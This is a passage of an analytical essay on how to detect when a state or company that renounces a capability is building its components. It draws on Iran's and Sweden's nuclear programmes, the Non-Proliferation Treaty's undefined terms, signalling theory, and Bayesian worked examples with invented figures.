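# Detecting when an actor that renounces a capability is building its components

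## How an actor can truthfully deny a capability while building its parts

A state, laboratory or company can renounce a capability and still complete, one at a time, most of the parts that the capability needs. The longest public record of this concerns nuclear weapons. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former foreign minister and former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, described the pattern in February 2024, when an interviewer on Iranian television asked him whether Iran could produce a nuclear bomb. In the translation by MEMRI (2024), a media-monitoring institute, Salehi replied that Iran had crossed all the scientific and technological thresholds, then said that a car needs a chassis, an engine, a wheel and a gearbox. The interviewer, who wanted a yes or a no, remarked that Salehi was being diplomatic. Salehi went on to say that Iran had built the gearbox and the engine, and that each part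 had its own role.

Salehi conceded that the parts exist but implicitly denied that anyone had assembled them or made them for that purpose. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, had been more direct three months earlier. Semafor's *Iran’s nuclear hints draw UN rebuke* (2024) quotes him as saying that Iran had the capability and a policy of not moving towards weapons. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, took Salehi to mean that Iran had everything in disassembled form, and asked Iran to tell him what it had. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, went further. Its *Analysis of the IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024) took the interview to suggest an unstructured weapons programme with only the assembly left to do, though Salehi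 mentioned no programme. Claims to have components need as much checking as denials, and Salehi may have claimed too much. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) says IAEA reports have indicated that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

The *end state* is the finished capability that an actor says it does not have or will not build, such as a nuclear weapon or a superintelligent AI. A *declaration of restraint* is a public statement, pledge or treaty commitment not to reach the end state. A *component* is a material, skill, facility, team or system that the end state requires and that also has other uses. *Accumulation* is the gradual completion of components, whether or not anyone intends to reach the end state.

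Components are *dual-use*, meaning they serve both an accepted purpose and the renounced one, but to very different degrees. Uranium fuel for power reactors is typically less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons uranium is about 90 per cent. Material between those levels is hard to explain by an accepted purpose but still legal. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, places enrichment beyond 20 per cent among the activities that have few legitimate peaceful uses but that no treaty forbids.

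Levite and Dalton also complain that writers on nuclear policy use "latency" and "hedging" interchangeably, and they separate the two by purpose. *Latency* is the build-up of advanced nuclear capabilities through peaceful or other military programmes, without any plan to create a weapons option. In *hedging*, a state deliberately develops what it would need to build weapons but holds off building them for now. Levite and Dalton treat a *threshold state* as the most advanced form of hedging, able to have a first nuclear explosive about three to six months after deciding to build one. On their scale, which they call rough, a latent state is more than two years from a weapon and a hedging state more than six months. They think a state that has already made the cores and other weapon parts but keeps them apart has arguably passed the threshold, because it could assemble a weapon in hours or days.

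Japan shows that capability and intent need not rise together, although they do on the scale. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but they find little public evidence that it has active plans for a weapons option. Japan is at or near the threshold if judged only by how soon it could build a weapon, but latent if judged by purpose. Knowing only that a state is close to a weapon is therefore not enough to tell which of the three terms applies.

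### Five ways for a denial to be true

A government in any of these positions can truthfully say that it has no bomb. Often nobody has decided to build one. According to Levite and Dalton, Taiwanese officials in the 1970s and 1980s wanted to reach the point where they could build a weapon, and to leave the decision to build it for later. A government in that position can truthfully say, for as long as it likes, that it has not decided to build a bomb.

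An actor's denial can also be truthful when each part has a use of its own, as Salehi said of the gearbox. Japan's plutonium reprocessing serves a civil power programme. A chemist who makes mirror-image proteins for drug research can sincerely reject mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that such molecules might help to build.

An actor can also keep its denial truthful by defining the capability narrowly. India described the nuclear device it exploded in 1974 as peaceful, although such devices used the same technology as weapons (National Security Archive, *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, 2008). An AI company that promises not to build superintelligence has similar latitude if it decides for itself what the word means.

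The people who deny a capability may not be the people building its parts. A foreign minister can repeat the government's policy in good faith without having seen a laboratory's work plan. Levite and Dalton list secrecy and compartmentation among the ordinary features of nuclear programmes, and add that nuclear work can run ahead of a formal decision or go on without one. Subordinates can also misinform leaders, as when Iraqi nuclear scientists promised Saddam Hussein a pace of progress that was not technically feasible. These denials are true in a weaker sense than in the other cases, since the speaker is honest and the statement may hold for the speaker's own ministry, but it can still be false of the state as a whole.

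Lastly, the actor may change its mind. In Levite and Dalton's reading, India decided to manufacture nuclear weapons only in the late 1980s or early 1990s. An Indian official who denied in 1975 that the country was making them could have been telling the truth, but the denial would not have predicted the weapons tests of 1998. An actor may also give up a capability it once wanted. Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* recounts how Sweden aspired to nuclear weapons in the 1950s and gave up the option by treaty in 1968.

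Lying is different, because a liar asserts something he knows is false. Iran's record includes concealment as well as careful wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* describes an IAEA investigation, begun in 2002, that uncovered clandestine activities, some of which breached Iran's agreement with the agency. Inspectors can expose a lie about hidden plants by finding one, but even finding every component would not disprove a truthful denial of the end state, because the speaker never denied having the components.

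### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves undefined

International law allows states to do much of this. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but it defines neither act.

A Soviet draft of September 1965 would also have forbidden states to "prepare for the manufacture" of nuclear weapons, according to the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker (2016, online edition of a history first published in 1980). The American draft, as amended in March 1966, mentioned preparation only where one state helped another, so it would not have restricted a state preparing alone. The final text does not ban preparation.

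In February 1966, Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the disarmament talks in Geneva, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked which rung it was reasonable to block. She said that a ban on the final act alone would come late, after a long series of decisions. Probing politicians' first thoughts and scientists' laboratory research would be difficult, and many would call it undesirable interference. She asked whether the negotiators could find a point in the middle, but they did not. In November 1967, the Swiss government told the two chairmen that it read the prohibition as leaving out uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction for civil purposes.

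The United States thought a comprehensive definition of manufacture impossible at that stage and offered a test of purpose instead. William Foster, the head of its arms control agency, told the Senate that evidence that an activity was aimed at a nuclear explosive device would tend to show a breach. Making parts that have no use except in such a device would count as manufacture. Enrichment and stockpiling for a peaceful programme would not, if they were under *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks what states declare. Foster's test is clear about single-use parts, but whether dual-use components count depends entirely on their purpose. The physicist James Acton, in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), objected that peaceful intent is impossible to determine in practice.

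*Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs* (Bailey, 1968), sent in April 1968 by Australia's representative in Ottawa, relays a written opinion from Canada's government lawyers. They held that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, and that research for a peaceful purpose stayed lawful even if it was also relevant to a bomb. How far the ban reached depended on how broadly one read "manufacture". The lawyers thought technicians should decide when manufacturing begins, but suspected that the technicians would disagree.

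A few weeks later the American political scientist Richard Rosecrance described the consequence in a secret paper that reached the secretary of state two days before the United Nations General Assembly endorsed the treaty. States could lawfully reach what Rosecrance called "nuclear pregnancy", with peaceful programmes so advanced that they could assemble and detonate a bomb at short notice. They could stockpile fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a weapon, and then leave the treaty. The paper, which the National Security Archive published in 2008, makes it hard to argue that the gap surprised US officials.

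It is less certain whether the negotiators wanted the gap. Levite and Dalton describe it as a bargain in which states would renounce weapons only if they kept an option for extreme circumstances and could withdraw with ninety days' notice. Australia fits that account because its prime minister, John Gorton, objected in 1968 to giving up the nuclear option for twenty-five years, and its atomic energy staff were confident that they could make a weapon quickly. Shaker's history also supports a simpler explanation, that no one could write a definition early enough to be useful and narrow enough for states with civil programmes to accept. Both explanations could be true, and the legal result is the same under either.

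Inspections do not rule out such work, because the inspectors' remit covers only part of what a nuclear weapon requires. Levite and Dalton list five areas: fissile material, warhead design and construction, delivery vehicles, the military organisation to handle the weapons, and a strategy for holding the option. The IAEA focuses on nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, said in 2005 that the agency had no all-embracing mandate to look for every computer study of weapons work. It can ask to visit sites without nuclear material, but its member states disagree about how far that right extends.

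### Intention and time to capability

A forecaster who meets a declaration of restraint needs to judge both what the actor intends and how soon it could have the capability, whatever it intends. American statements about Iran show how different the answers can be. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025 the US intelligence agencies said publicly that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In May of that year, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. These statements could both be correct. It would be a mistake to read the one-week estimate as a forecast of an Iranian bomb, or to infer that Iran was far from a bomb because it was not building one.

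Time to capability also depends on which capability one means. In the spring of 2022, State Department officials estimated that Iran would need as little as one week for the uranium and about one year for the remaining steps to a weapon. A year later, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mark Milley, estimated "several months" for a weapon without explaining his assumptions. Such figures estimate how long a state would need if it decided to go ahead and took a particular route. The best-known figure, the one-year minimum that negotiators built into the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought covert ones more likely. Analysts prefer to measure fissile material because it is a bottleneck they can observe and count. Progress in the other four areas is harder to see, so the most precise estimate covers only part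 of the work needed for a weapon. For Iran, even that estimate is now uncertain, because the IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the airstrikes of June 2025, more strikes followed from February 2026, and the state of the programme is unclear.

Estimates of intention can also be wrong because leaders are divided or undecided, or because their aims shift over a programme that lasts decades. Governments may also have motives to hide a wish for weapons, or to appear closer to having them than they are. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, told American officials in June 1968 that it would be a mistake to make clear to the Arab states that they faced no Israeli nuclear threat. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argued that intelligence estimates and academic studies had often ascribed an intent to acquire weapons to states that had little or no desire for them, largely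 because analysts did not seriously consider other explanations for the activity. Some governments, for example, moved towards the threshold as a bargaining tactic, to win security guarantees or arms supplies in return for stopping.

Judging an actor's intentions correctly matters more as the actor gets closer to a weapon. While the weapon is years away, an outside government can misjudge those intentions and still have time to notice new construction and react. When it is only weeks or months away, the government has far less time to correct the mistake. Levite and Dalton observe that, once Iran had reached the threshold, American assessments under President Biden came to depend mainly on how one judged its leaders' intentions. If those leaders had not decided whether to build a weapon, even perfect access to their deliberations would have shown only that they were undecided.

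## What theory says a denial and a component are worth as evidence

Outside governments seldom get such access, so they have to judge from what leaders say and whatever components they can detect. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied how far a listener in that position should believe a speaker. Much of their work rests on the idea that a statement is evidence only if actors with different plans differ in how likely they are to make it. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons will deny wanting them, but most governments that are secretly building them will too, so a listener learns little from one more denial.

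### Cheap talk

A denial is *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, the listener cannot verify it and a lie brings no direct penalty. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows some fact, such as how close its country is to a weapon, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The receiver knows that the sender may have reasons to distort the truth and takes them into account. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver learns more as the two sides' interests come closer together.

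Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) cover the two extreme cases. If both sides always want the same action, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver does no better than with "babbling", messages unrelated to the truth. Most governments that argue over a nuclear programme are between these extremes, since even enemies usually want to avoid a war by mistake. Kharrazi's remark that Iran had the capability but a policy of not moving towards weapons is as coarse as the model predicts. It would have been true of a state a few weeks from a weapon and of one that still needed a year or more.

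Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which a threatened state has options besides fighting or backing down, such as arming, changing its alliances or striking first. In that model, diplomatic statements can change an adversary's beliefs about a state's intentions even when they are cheap talk, meaning that making them carries no direct penalty. One interpretation is that a hostile statement always carries some risk, because it gives the other side a reason to prepare. This risk adds less credibility to denials than to threats, since a state that denies hostile plans provokes nobody. By the same reasoning, an admission deserves more weight than a denial, although a government that hopes to trade its nuclear programme for something else has a motive to exaggerate it.

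### Declarations that cost something

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how a costly act can convey information that words cannot. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant is. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2, and any given amount of education takes the more productive workers half as much money and effort as it takes the others. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everybody else.

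Suppose the required education would cost the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive workers 0.75, and would raise the pay of either by 1. Only the more productive workers would get it, so the employer could tell the groups apart even though the education had made nobody more productive. If it cost the less productive workers only 0.8, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing. A signal works only if it costs less for the people it is meant to identify, and costs the others more than they would gain from sending it.

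The same condition applies to a declaration of restraint. It distinguishes a *restrained* actor, which is not seeking the end state, from a *pursuer*, which is, only if a pursuer would have to give up more to make it. A bare denial requires neither actor to give up anything.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to take on such costs. They can *sink costs* by incurring them at once, as when they mobilise troops, or *tie their hands*, so that they incur costs only if they later go back on their word, for instance when their own voters punish them. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff by either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although that brings a greater risk of war. Some real leaders do bluff, and Fearon left open why the model's logic fails in those cases.

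Fearon was writing about threats and commitments in foreign policy, but his distinction also applies to promises of restraint. A state that dismantles an enrichment plant sinks a cost, and one that signs a treaty backed by inspections and sanctions ties its hands. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, counts commitment and costly signalling among the main ways international institutions might influence states. How much the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties a state's hands depends on what the state wants. One that wants a finished weapon soon gives up a great deal by joining. A hedging state can go on enriching uranium under safeguards and can leave at ninety days' notice, so it gives up little more by joining than a state with no military interest does. By Spence's condition, membership is therefore some evidence that a state is not building a bomb now, but it does little to distinguish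 hedging from latency.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two mechanisms to Fearon's. *Installment costs* are future costs that an actor must pay whatever happens, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a NATO base. *Reducible costs* are costs that an actor pays now but can offset later by keeping its word. Quek tested all four mechanisms in controlled experiments. Each made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Because the experiments measured what people believed, they show that audiences discount small gestures, but not whether audiences are right to do so.

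A declaration that is easy for an honest speaker to make can also be informative, provided that it lets others check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and models of verifiable disclosure at the other. In those models, which the economists Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A state that declares its nuclear material and admits inspectors moves some way from cheap talk towards verifiable disclosure. Once others can check a declaration, a refusal to make one becomes suspicious, because an actor with nothing to hide would usually gain by proving it. Refusals can still be innocent, since a company may have commercial secrets to protect and a government may fear that inspectors will pass on the location of its military sites. A clean inspection also supports a denial only for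 what the inspectors are allowed to check, which under safeguards is mainly nuclear material.

### A worked example in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. All the numbers in the example below are invented, and nobody knows the true values for any real group of actors.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a group of actors are pursuing the end state. This is the *prior*, the probability an analyst gives to any one actor pursuing it before looking at evidence about that actor. Suppose also that 90 per cent of pursuers and 95 per cent of restrained actors issue a denial, and that 60 per cent of pursuers and 15 per cent of restrained actors have a certain component. The table applies these rates to 1,000 actors, assuming that among both pursuers and restrained actors, those that issue a denial are as likely to have the component as those that do not.

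| Evidence | Pursuers | Restrained actors | Probability of pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Denial | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| Denial and component | 54 | 128 | 30% |
| The same, with a second trace wrongly counted as independent | 32 | 19 | 63% |

The denial lowers the probability of pursuit by half a percentage point, and the component then raises it by about twenty points. The difference comes from the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing a sign if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. For the component it is 60 divided by 15, or 4. For the denial it is 90 divided by 95, or about 0.95, which is close to the ratio of 1 that would mean no information. An analyst updates by multiplying the odds by the ratio. After the denial, the odds of pursuit are 90 to 855, or about 0.105. Multiplying by 4 for the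 component gives 0.42, or a probability of about 30 per cent.

Even so, about seven in ten of the actors that issue a denial and have the component are restrained. An analyst who treated the component as proof would usually raise a *false positive*, an alarm about a programme that does not exist. This happens because there are so many more restrained actors to begin with that a small share of them outnumbers a large share of the pursuers. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, which should reflect the base rate, the share of comparable past actors that went on to the end state.

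Failing to find the component is evidence too. If a thorough search found nothing, the probability would fall from 9.5 per cent to 4.7 per cent, though it would fall less if the search could easily have missed the component.

The same arithmetic shows what burdens and checks add to a declaration. Suppose a declaration required inspections, which 95 per cent of restrained actors but only 30 per cent of pursuers would accept. The probability that an actor was a pursuer would fall from 10 per cent to 3.4 per cent if it accepted and rise to 61 per cent if it refused. Restrained actors would behave as they did when a denial required nothing of them, so the declaration would become informative only because most pursuers would no longer make it.

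The last line of the table shows double counting, which is an easy mistake to make. Suppose the analyst has already counted the component, a new production plant, and then finds job advertisements for engineers to work there. If every actor with such a plant advertises for engineers, the advertisements add nothing and the probability stays at 30 per cent. An analyst who treats them as new evidence with their own ratio of 4 will multiply the odds again and reach 63 per cent. A third trace counted in the same way would raise the figure to 87 per cent, although nobody had discovered any new activity. The analyst needs to know how much more common the advertisements are among pursuers than among restrained actors when both already have the plant. This is often hard to find out, because a satellite image and an import record that concern the same building may reach the analyst from different offices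 and look unrelated.

Figures such as 60 and 15 per cent are also hard to estimate. Spence's employer learns how productive workers are after hiring them, and corrects his beliefs with each new group. Analysts of weapons programmes have far fewer cases and may wait decades for an outcome. The actors they study can also react to being watched. Spence, borrowing terms from the political scientist Robert Jervis, used *signals* for characteristics a person can change, such as education, and *indices* for those a person cannot, such as age. Most traces of a programme are signals in this sense. A laboratory that knows analysts are reading its job advertisements can recruit privately, and the earlier likelihood ratio will then be wrong.

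### Why the share of completed parts misleads about time

Counting finished components can lead an analyst to underestimate how long an actor still needs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an end state needs five parts and an actor has completed four. If the fifth takes 24 months and assembly takes another six, the actor is still 30 months away.

Another actor may have finished only the slow part, which leaves it with 20 per cent of its parts complete. If each of the remaining four takes six months and it can build them in parallel, it needs 12 months, including six for assembly. If it has to build them one after another, it needs 30. When an actor can build the parts in parallel, the time left is the time for the slowest unfinished part plus the time for assembly, however many parts are finished.

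South Africa's programme shows that components need not appear in the expected order. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. According to Levite and Dalton, the country had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium, although a test site looks like one of the last things a weapons programme would need.

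For nuclear weapons, the slowest part to obtain is usually the fissile material. Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that a state may obtain this material late in a programme, possibly from abroad. In the example, an actor that bought the missing fifth part would cut the remaining time from 30 months to six. Dalton and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on critical path analysis, in which an analyst looks for the sequence of steps that determines when a project can finish, because many states have tried several routes to a weapon at the same time. Secrecy makes the timing even harder to judge. Levite and Dalton presume that a state working covertly would need longer than one that openly broke its commitments, but they think it would be extremely difficult to work out how much longer.

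### The nuclear firewall and its five tests

Carnegie's researchers spent six years on *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* and consulted dozens of experts and officials from around the world. They wanted to separate weapons work from other nuclear work without relying on the definition that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks. Their framework rates single activities and whole programmes by colour: green for peaceful, yellow for dual-use, and red for those that are only, or very probably, for making weapons.

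Dalton and colleagues concluded that a single *indicator*, an observable sign that an analyst takes as evidence of an actor's path, is rarely enough. Some of the dual-use technologies involved are now available to any advanced economy. Levite (2014), in *Criteria for the Assessment of Undeclared Nuclear Weapons Development*, had already observed that many activities essential to a weapons effort have plenty of other possible explanations. Even preparing for a nuclear test doesn't reliably show that a state will acquire weapons. South Africa and Brazil both made such preparations, but South Africa went on to build a handful of weapons, while Brazil sealed its two test shafts in 1990 and never acquired any.

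After inspectors failed to detect what Iraq was doing before 1991, the IAEA drew up the Physical Model, a guide to the possible routes to weapons material that grades each indicator as strong, medium or weak. According to Dalton and colleagues, the agency's analysts have no method for assessing what several indicators mean together. In the Bayes example, a second trace was weaker evidence than it seemed because it came from the same activity as the first. But a second activity is sometimes stronger evidence than it seems, because two activities that look innocent separately can make little sense together except in a weapons programme. Carnegie's researchers identified some such pairs and withheld the details.

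The framework has five tests. The IAEA already applies two of them, checking whether a state's declared material and activities are as the state describes them (*correctness*) and whether it has left anything out (*completeness*). A hedging state can pass both by declaring everything it has while it keeps building. Dalton and colleagues therefore added *compatibility*, *cohesion* and *consistency*, which concern the purpose of the state's activities.

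*Compatibility* is how well each activity fits the peaceful purpose the state gives for it, in scale, timing and economic sense. A country that says it enriches uranium for power stations should have power stations that need the fuel, or firm plans for them, as well as a plant that can turn the uranium into fuel rods. If enrichment starts long before any reactor could use the product, the explanation is less believable.

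To judge *cohesion*, an assessor looks at whether separate activities are connected and together cover most of the known elements of a weapons programme. Universities, private firms and a defence ministry may each do something relevant without any coordination. The evidence of a programme is stronger if one office directs all of them, or if the armed forces start training units to store and handle weapons the state does not have. Such military preparations are hard to see and individually somewhat ambiguous, but in several past programmes they began years before the weapon was ready, so they can give early warning.

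To judge *consistency*, an assessor compares the programme with what genuine civil programmes normally have, such as safety regulators, security rules, environmental controls and liability arrangements. A reactor supposedly for making medical isotopes should have certified quality control and a way to get the product to hospitals. A rocket programme supposedly for launching satellites should have ground stations to receive their signals. If these are missing, the assessor has found something that a list of weapons components would not have revealed.

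A state that knows the tests can try to pass them, so Dalton and colleagues suggest keeping parts of the framework confidential, though they accept that secrecy might weaken it as a deterrent. Spence's condition suggests that consistency should be among the harder tests to cheat, because a pursuer has to pay for the regulator and the ground stations purely as cover, while a civil operator needs them anyway.

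Dalton and colleagues also drafted an algorithm with two outputs. The first, latent capability, is the share of the activities required for a weapon that a state has worked on. It measures how complete a programme is, whatever its purpose. A simple ratio is open to the objection about slow parts. The researchers recognise this problem and say that an effective algorithm must allow for activities that run in parallel, follow one another or can replace one another. The second output is compatibility with the stated purpose. They consider it the more useful of the two for finding hidden efforts while a state is still some years from a weapon, but think both matter once the state is closer.

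Declarations play a modest part in the assessment. Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of fifteen yes-or-no factors that an assessor weighs as context. Most of the others concern conduct that outsiders can observe, such as a clean safeguards record over the past decade or regular publication of the programme's details.

Dalton and colleagues tried the framework and the draft algorithm on historical and contemporary cases, including peaceful programmes as well as attempts to get weapons, and refined both in light of the results. Because they adjusted the method to fit known cases, its success on those cases gives little idea of how well it would work on a new one. They acknowledge that the algorithm needs rigorous statistical modelling, which was beyond their resources, and they call for extensive independent testing of the framework.

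Dalton and colleagues also argue that assessors should tolerate more false positives when information is incomplete, because the aim is to start a conversation with a state early, before anyone considers punishing it. That is reasonable if a state with a bad rating only has to answer questions, but much less so if a rival government treats the rating as grounds for sanctions or an attack. Nothing in the framework prevents this, since Dalton and colleagues deliberately left open how governments should respond.

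### Whether the assessor's assumptions decide the result

Levite and Dalton, who both worked on the firewall, later raised a serious objection to any exercise of this kind. They think practically every method of judging how close a state is to the threshold is bound to be subjective, even if the assessors are expert, well informed and honest. Foreign experts typically come from countries that already have nuclear weapons, and they tend to judge by their own country's experience, which may be decades old and may reflect more caution than a newcomer has. Scientists inside the programme know far more about its condition, but they have never assembled a weapon and may underestimate the work that remains. Political leaders may play the findings up or down to suit other aims.

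Dalton and colleagues addressed much of this in their 2017 study. They drew on many experts with different backgrounds so that no single technical tradition or national culture would determine the indicators. They insisted that a country's identity should not prejudice the analysis, and they chose contextual factors that anyone could check from mostly public information, hoping that every user would reach the same conclusion. Levite and Dalton add that the framework reverses the usual approach in writing on proliferation. An assessor works backwards from what a weapon requires to the separate elements, and so can see what a state still lacks as well as which of its activities look worrying. The five tests also treat peaceful nuclear work as legitimate, and an assessor uses them to identify activities that need closer attention.

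These measures should reduce disagreement about what the evidence is, but they do less to reduce differences in assessors' prior beliefs. Suppose two assessors agree that a newly discovered component has a likelihood ratio of 4. If one initially gave the country a 2 per cent chance of pursuing a weapon and the other gave it 30 per cent, they will end at about 8 and 63 per cent. A strict rule of country neutrality would make them start from the same figure, but it would ignore real differences between countries. Dalton and colleagues do not require such strict neutrality. Their contextual factors include whether a state faces a lasting conflict with a major adversary and whether it is isolated internationally, which are plausible reasons for wanting a bomb. They class both factors as difficult to measure, so assessors have to rely on their own judgement of the country when they apply them.

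## Case histories from nuclear programmes: Sweden and Iran

Assessors who rely on their personal judgement of a country seldom find out how good that judgement was. Sweden is a rare case where it can be checked, because the country gave up its plans for nuclear weapons more than fifty years ago and later let a historian read the secret papers. Iran's case is still open, and other governments have had to judge it in real time from inspections, intelligence and official statements.

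### Sweden's two plans of 1958

*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) traces Sweden's nuclear weapons research through the archive of the National Defence Research Institute (FOA). Thomas Jonter, a historian, worked for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, which wanted to show the IAEA that all of this research had ended. The research began within days of the bombing of Japan. On 17 August 1945, the Supreme Commander of the armed forces applied to the government for research money without mentioning nuclear weapons, and parliament granted it. Only a small group of politicians, officers and researchers knew about the plans until 1954, when the Supreme Commander publicly called for a Swedish nuclear weapon and a serious national debate began.

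Civil and military work overlapped by design. FOA obtained its reactor studies from AB Atomenergi, a majority state-owned company founded in 1947 to develop civil nuclear power. In a companion report on the company, Jonter explains that the civil programme was meant to be able to include weapons manufacture if parliament ever agreed to it. In a study completed in 1955, FOA counted this overlap as an advantage, since most of the spending, experience and plants would still serve civil power if Sweden decided against a bomb. In Levite and Dalton's terms, this was hedging rather than latency, because the planners created the option on purpose.

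By July 1958 FOA had prepared two plans, one for each decision parliament might make. The *device programme*, to develop a weapon, needed 395 staff and about 120 million kronor between 1959 and 1965, and FOA expected a prototype in 1966. The *protection programme*, to learn how to defend the country against nuclear attack, needed 283 staff and 100 million kronor. That month parliament approved the protection programme and rejected the device programme. The approved plan still had 72 per cent of the staff and 83 per cent of the budget proposed for developing a weapon.

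The two plans were close in size because defending a country against a weapon requires knowing a lot about it. FOA wanted to work out how an attacker would use nuclear weapons, which tactics Swedish forces should adopt and how to design tanks and fortifications. The protection programme included work with plutonium, which did not need to be of weapons grade. The figures are plans, and Jonter does not say how much of the work appeared in both, so we cannot conclude that 83 per cent of a bomb programme went ahead. But a foreign analyst who knew only FOA's staff and budget would have struggled to tell which plan parliament had chosen.

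Parliament had not renounced nuclear weapons either. In its bill, the government openly postponed the decision. It ruled out research aimed directly at designing the weapons unless parliament decided otherwise, and argued that the technology was not yet advanced enough for a decision. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the prime minister, Tage Erlander, had favoured a Swedish weapon well into the 1950s. Postponement, which came to be called "freedom of action", let the party avoid choosing.

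### How protection research grew

FOA thought the limits were too narrow. Sweden had to prepare if it was to be able to choose quickly in a few years' time, and much of that preparation looked like design work. In December 1959, a committee of the Social Democratic party accepted that nobody could draw a clear line between protection research and design research. It recommended a broader definition of protection research and left doubtful cases to the government. It also argued that a decision on design research could wait until at least 1963, which would let the government keep "full freedom of action" until then without departing from the 1958 vote.

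The committee did set an outer limit. It thought protection research could never supply everything a weapon designer needs, because that would take experiments with weapons-grade material and more exact calculations. This limit would have helped an inspector, who can check for such material. It was much less useful for judging paper studies, which were FOA's most disputed activities.

In September 1959 FOA asked AB Atomenergi to study the technical and economic requirements for producing weapons-grade plutonium. The following year FOA asked for 5.6 million kronor to prepare information for the design of a weapon. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused the request in a bill because it would conflict with the government's 1958 position, but he also called the existing research too narrow and promised to widen it. A directive of May 1960 forbade research aimed at producing basic technical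 and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons. That spring and summer, AB Atomenergi delivered detailed reports on plutonium production, with estimates of cost and staff.

Jonter thinks the technical part of the company's work can pass as protection research, since a country has to understand weapons to defend itself against them. He finds the cost estimates much harder to explain, because a defender does not need to know what it would cost to make the weapon at home. His reasoning resembles the compatibility test in Carnegie's firewall. In FOA's favour, it had ordered the reports eight months before the directive existed. The protection programme of 1958 had already excluded the use of weapons-grade plutonium, but FOA was only asking for information about it.

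The directive bound FOA but not the Supreme Commander, so he could ask for a study of Swedish weapons, and FOA's researchers could help with it. In February 1962, a group he relied on for his next defence plan recommended acquiring nuclear weapons gradually. Sweden would put off the final decision until it could add weapons to its forces relatively quickly. Meanwhile, it would take every step needed to prepare, including research into the necessary plants. The group insisted that these steps must not prejudge the decision. Sweden should stop its preparations and destroy the plants if other countries agreed on an international ban, and acquire the weapons if they did not. The group put the cost at about 5 per cent of the defence budget over ten years.

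Official papers seldom describe accumulation so plainly. The group's members said they favoured a bomb, yet their proposal would have let the government keep saying truthfully that it had not decided to build one. An outsider who obtained the paper would have learned what the military planners wanted, but not what the cabinet would do.

From the financial year 1962/63, FOA's directives no longer included the prohibition. Jonter found no document explaining why. He thinks the government needed the research to be able to choose, but did not want to ask parliament for permission while opposition to a Swedish bomb was growing. With the limit gone, FOA could no longer breach it, so anyone who judged Sweden by its compliance with its own rules would have seen an improvement in 1962, even though the work had not become more restrained.

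Swedish scientists described this position to foreigners fairly accurately. In January 1963 Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked the Swedish chemist Jan Rydberg whether Sweden was planning to produce nuclear weapons. Rydberg replied that Sweden had no such programme, but that its protection research produced knowledge that would be practically useful if it decided to acquire nuclear weapons. Seaborg said that he understood, and that the United States took a very negative view of such a development. Rydberg's admission about the research was much more informative than his denial, because it could only make Sweden's relations with Washington more difficult.

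### Whether the Swedish public was misled

The argument about these years began in 1985, when the journalist Christer Larsson published a long series in the magazine *Ny Teknik*. Larsson argued that a small group of ministers, officers and researchers had misled the public, parliament and even part of the government. He said they had secretly pushed through plutonium production, design research and the manufacture of weapon parts, against parliament's guidelines.

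The government appointed Olof Forssberg, the head of the defence department's legal secretariat, to investigate. Forssberg had full access to FOA's archive, and in 1987 he rejected Larsson's account on practically every point. He found that FOA had followed the government's rules, and that the government knew what the research contained and had kept parliament informed. He argued that parliament had banned only research aimed directly at design, not every activity whose results might help a designer.

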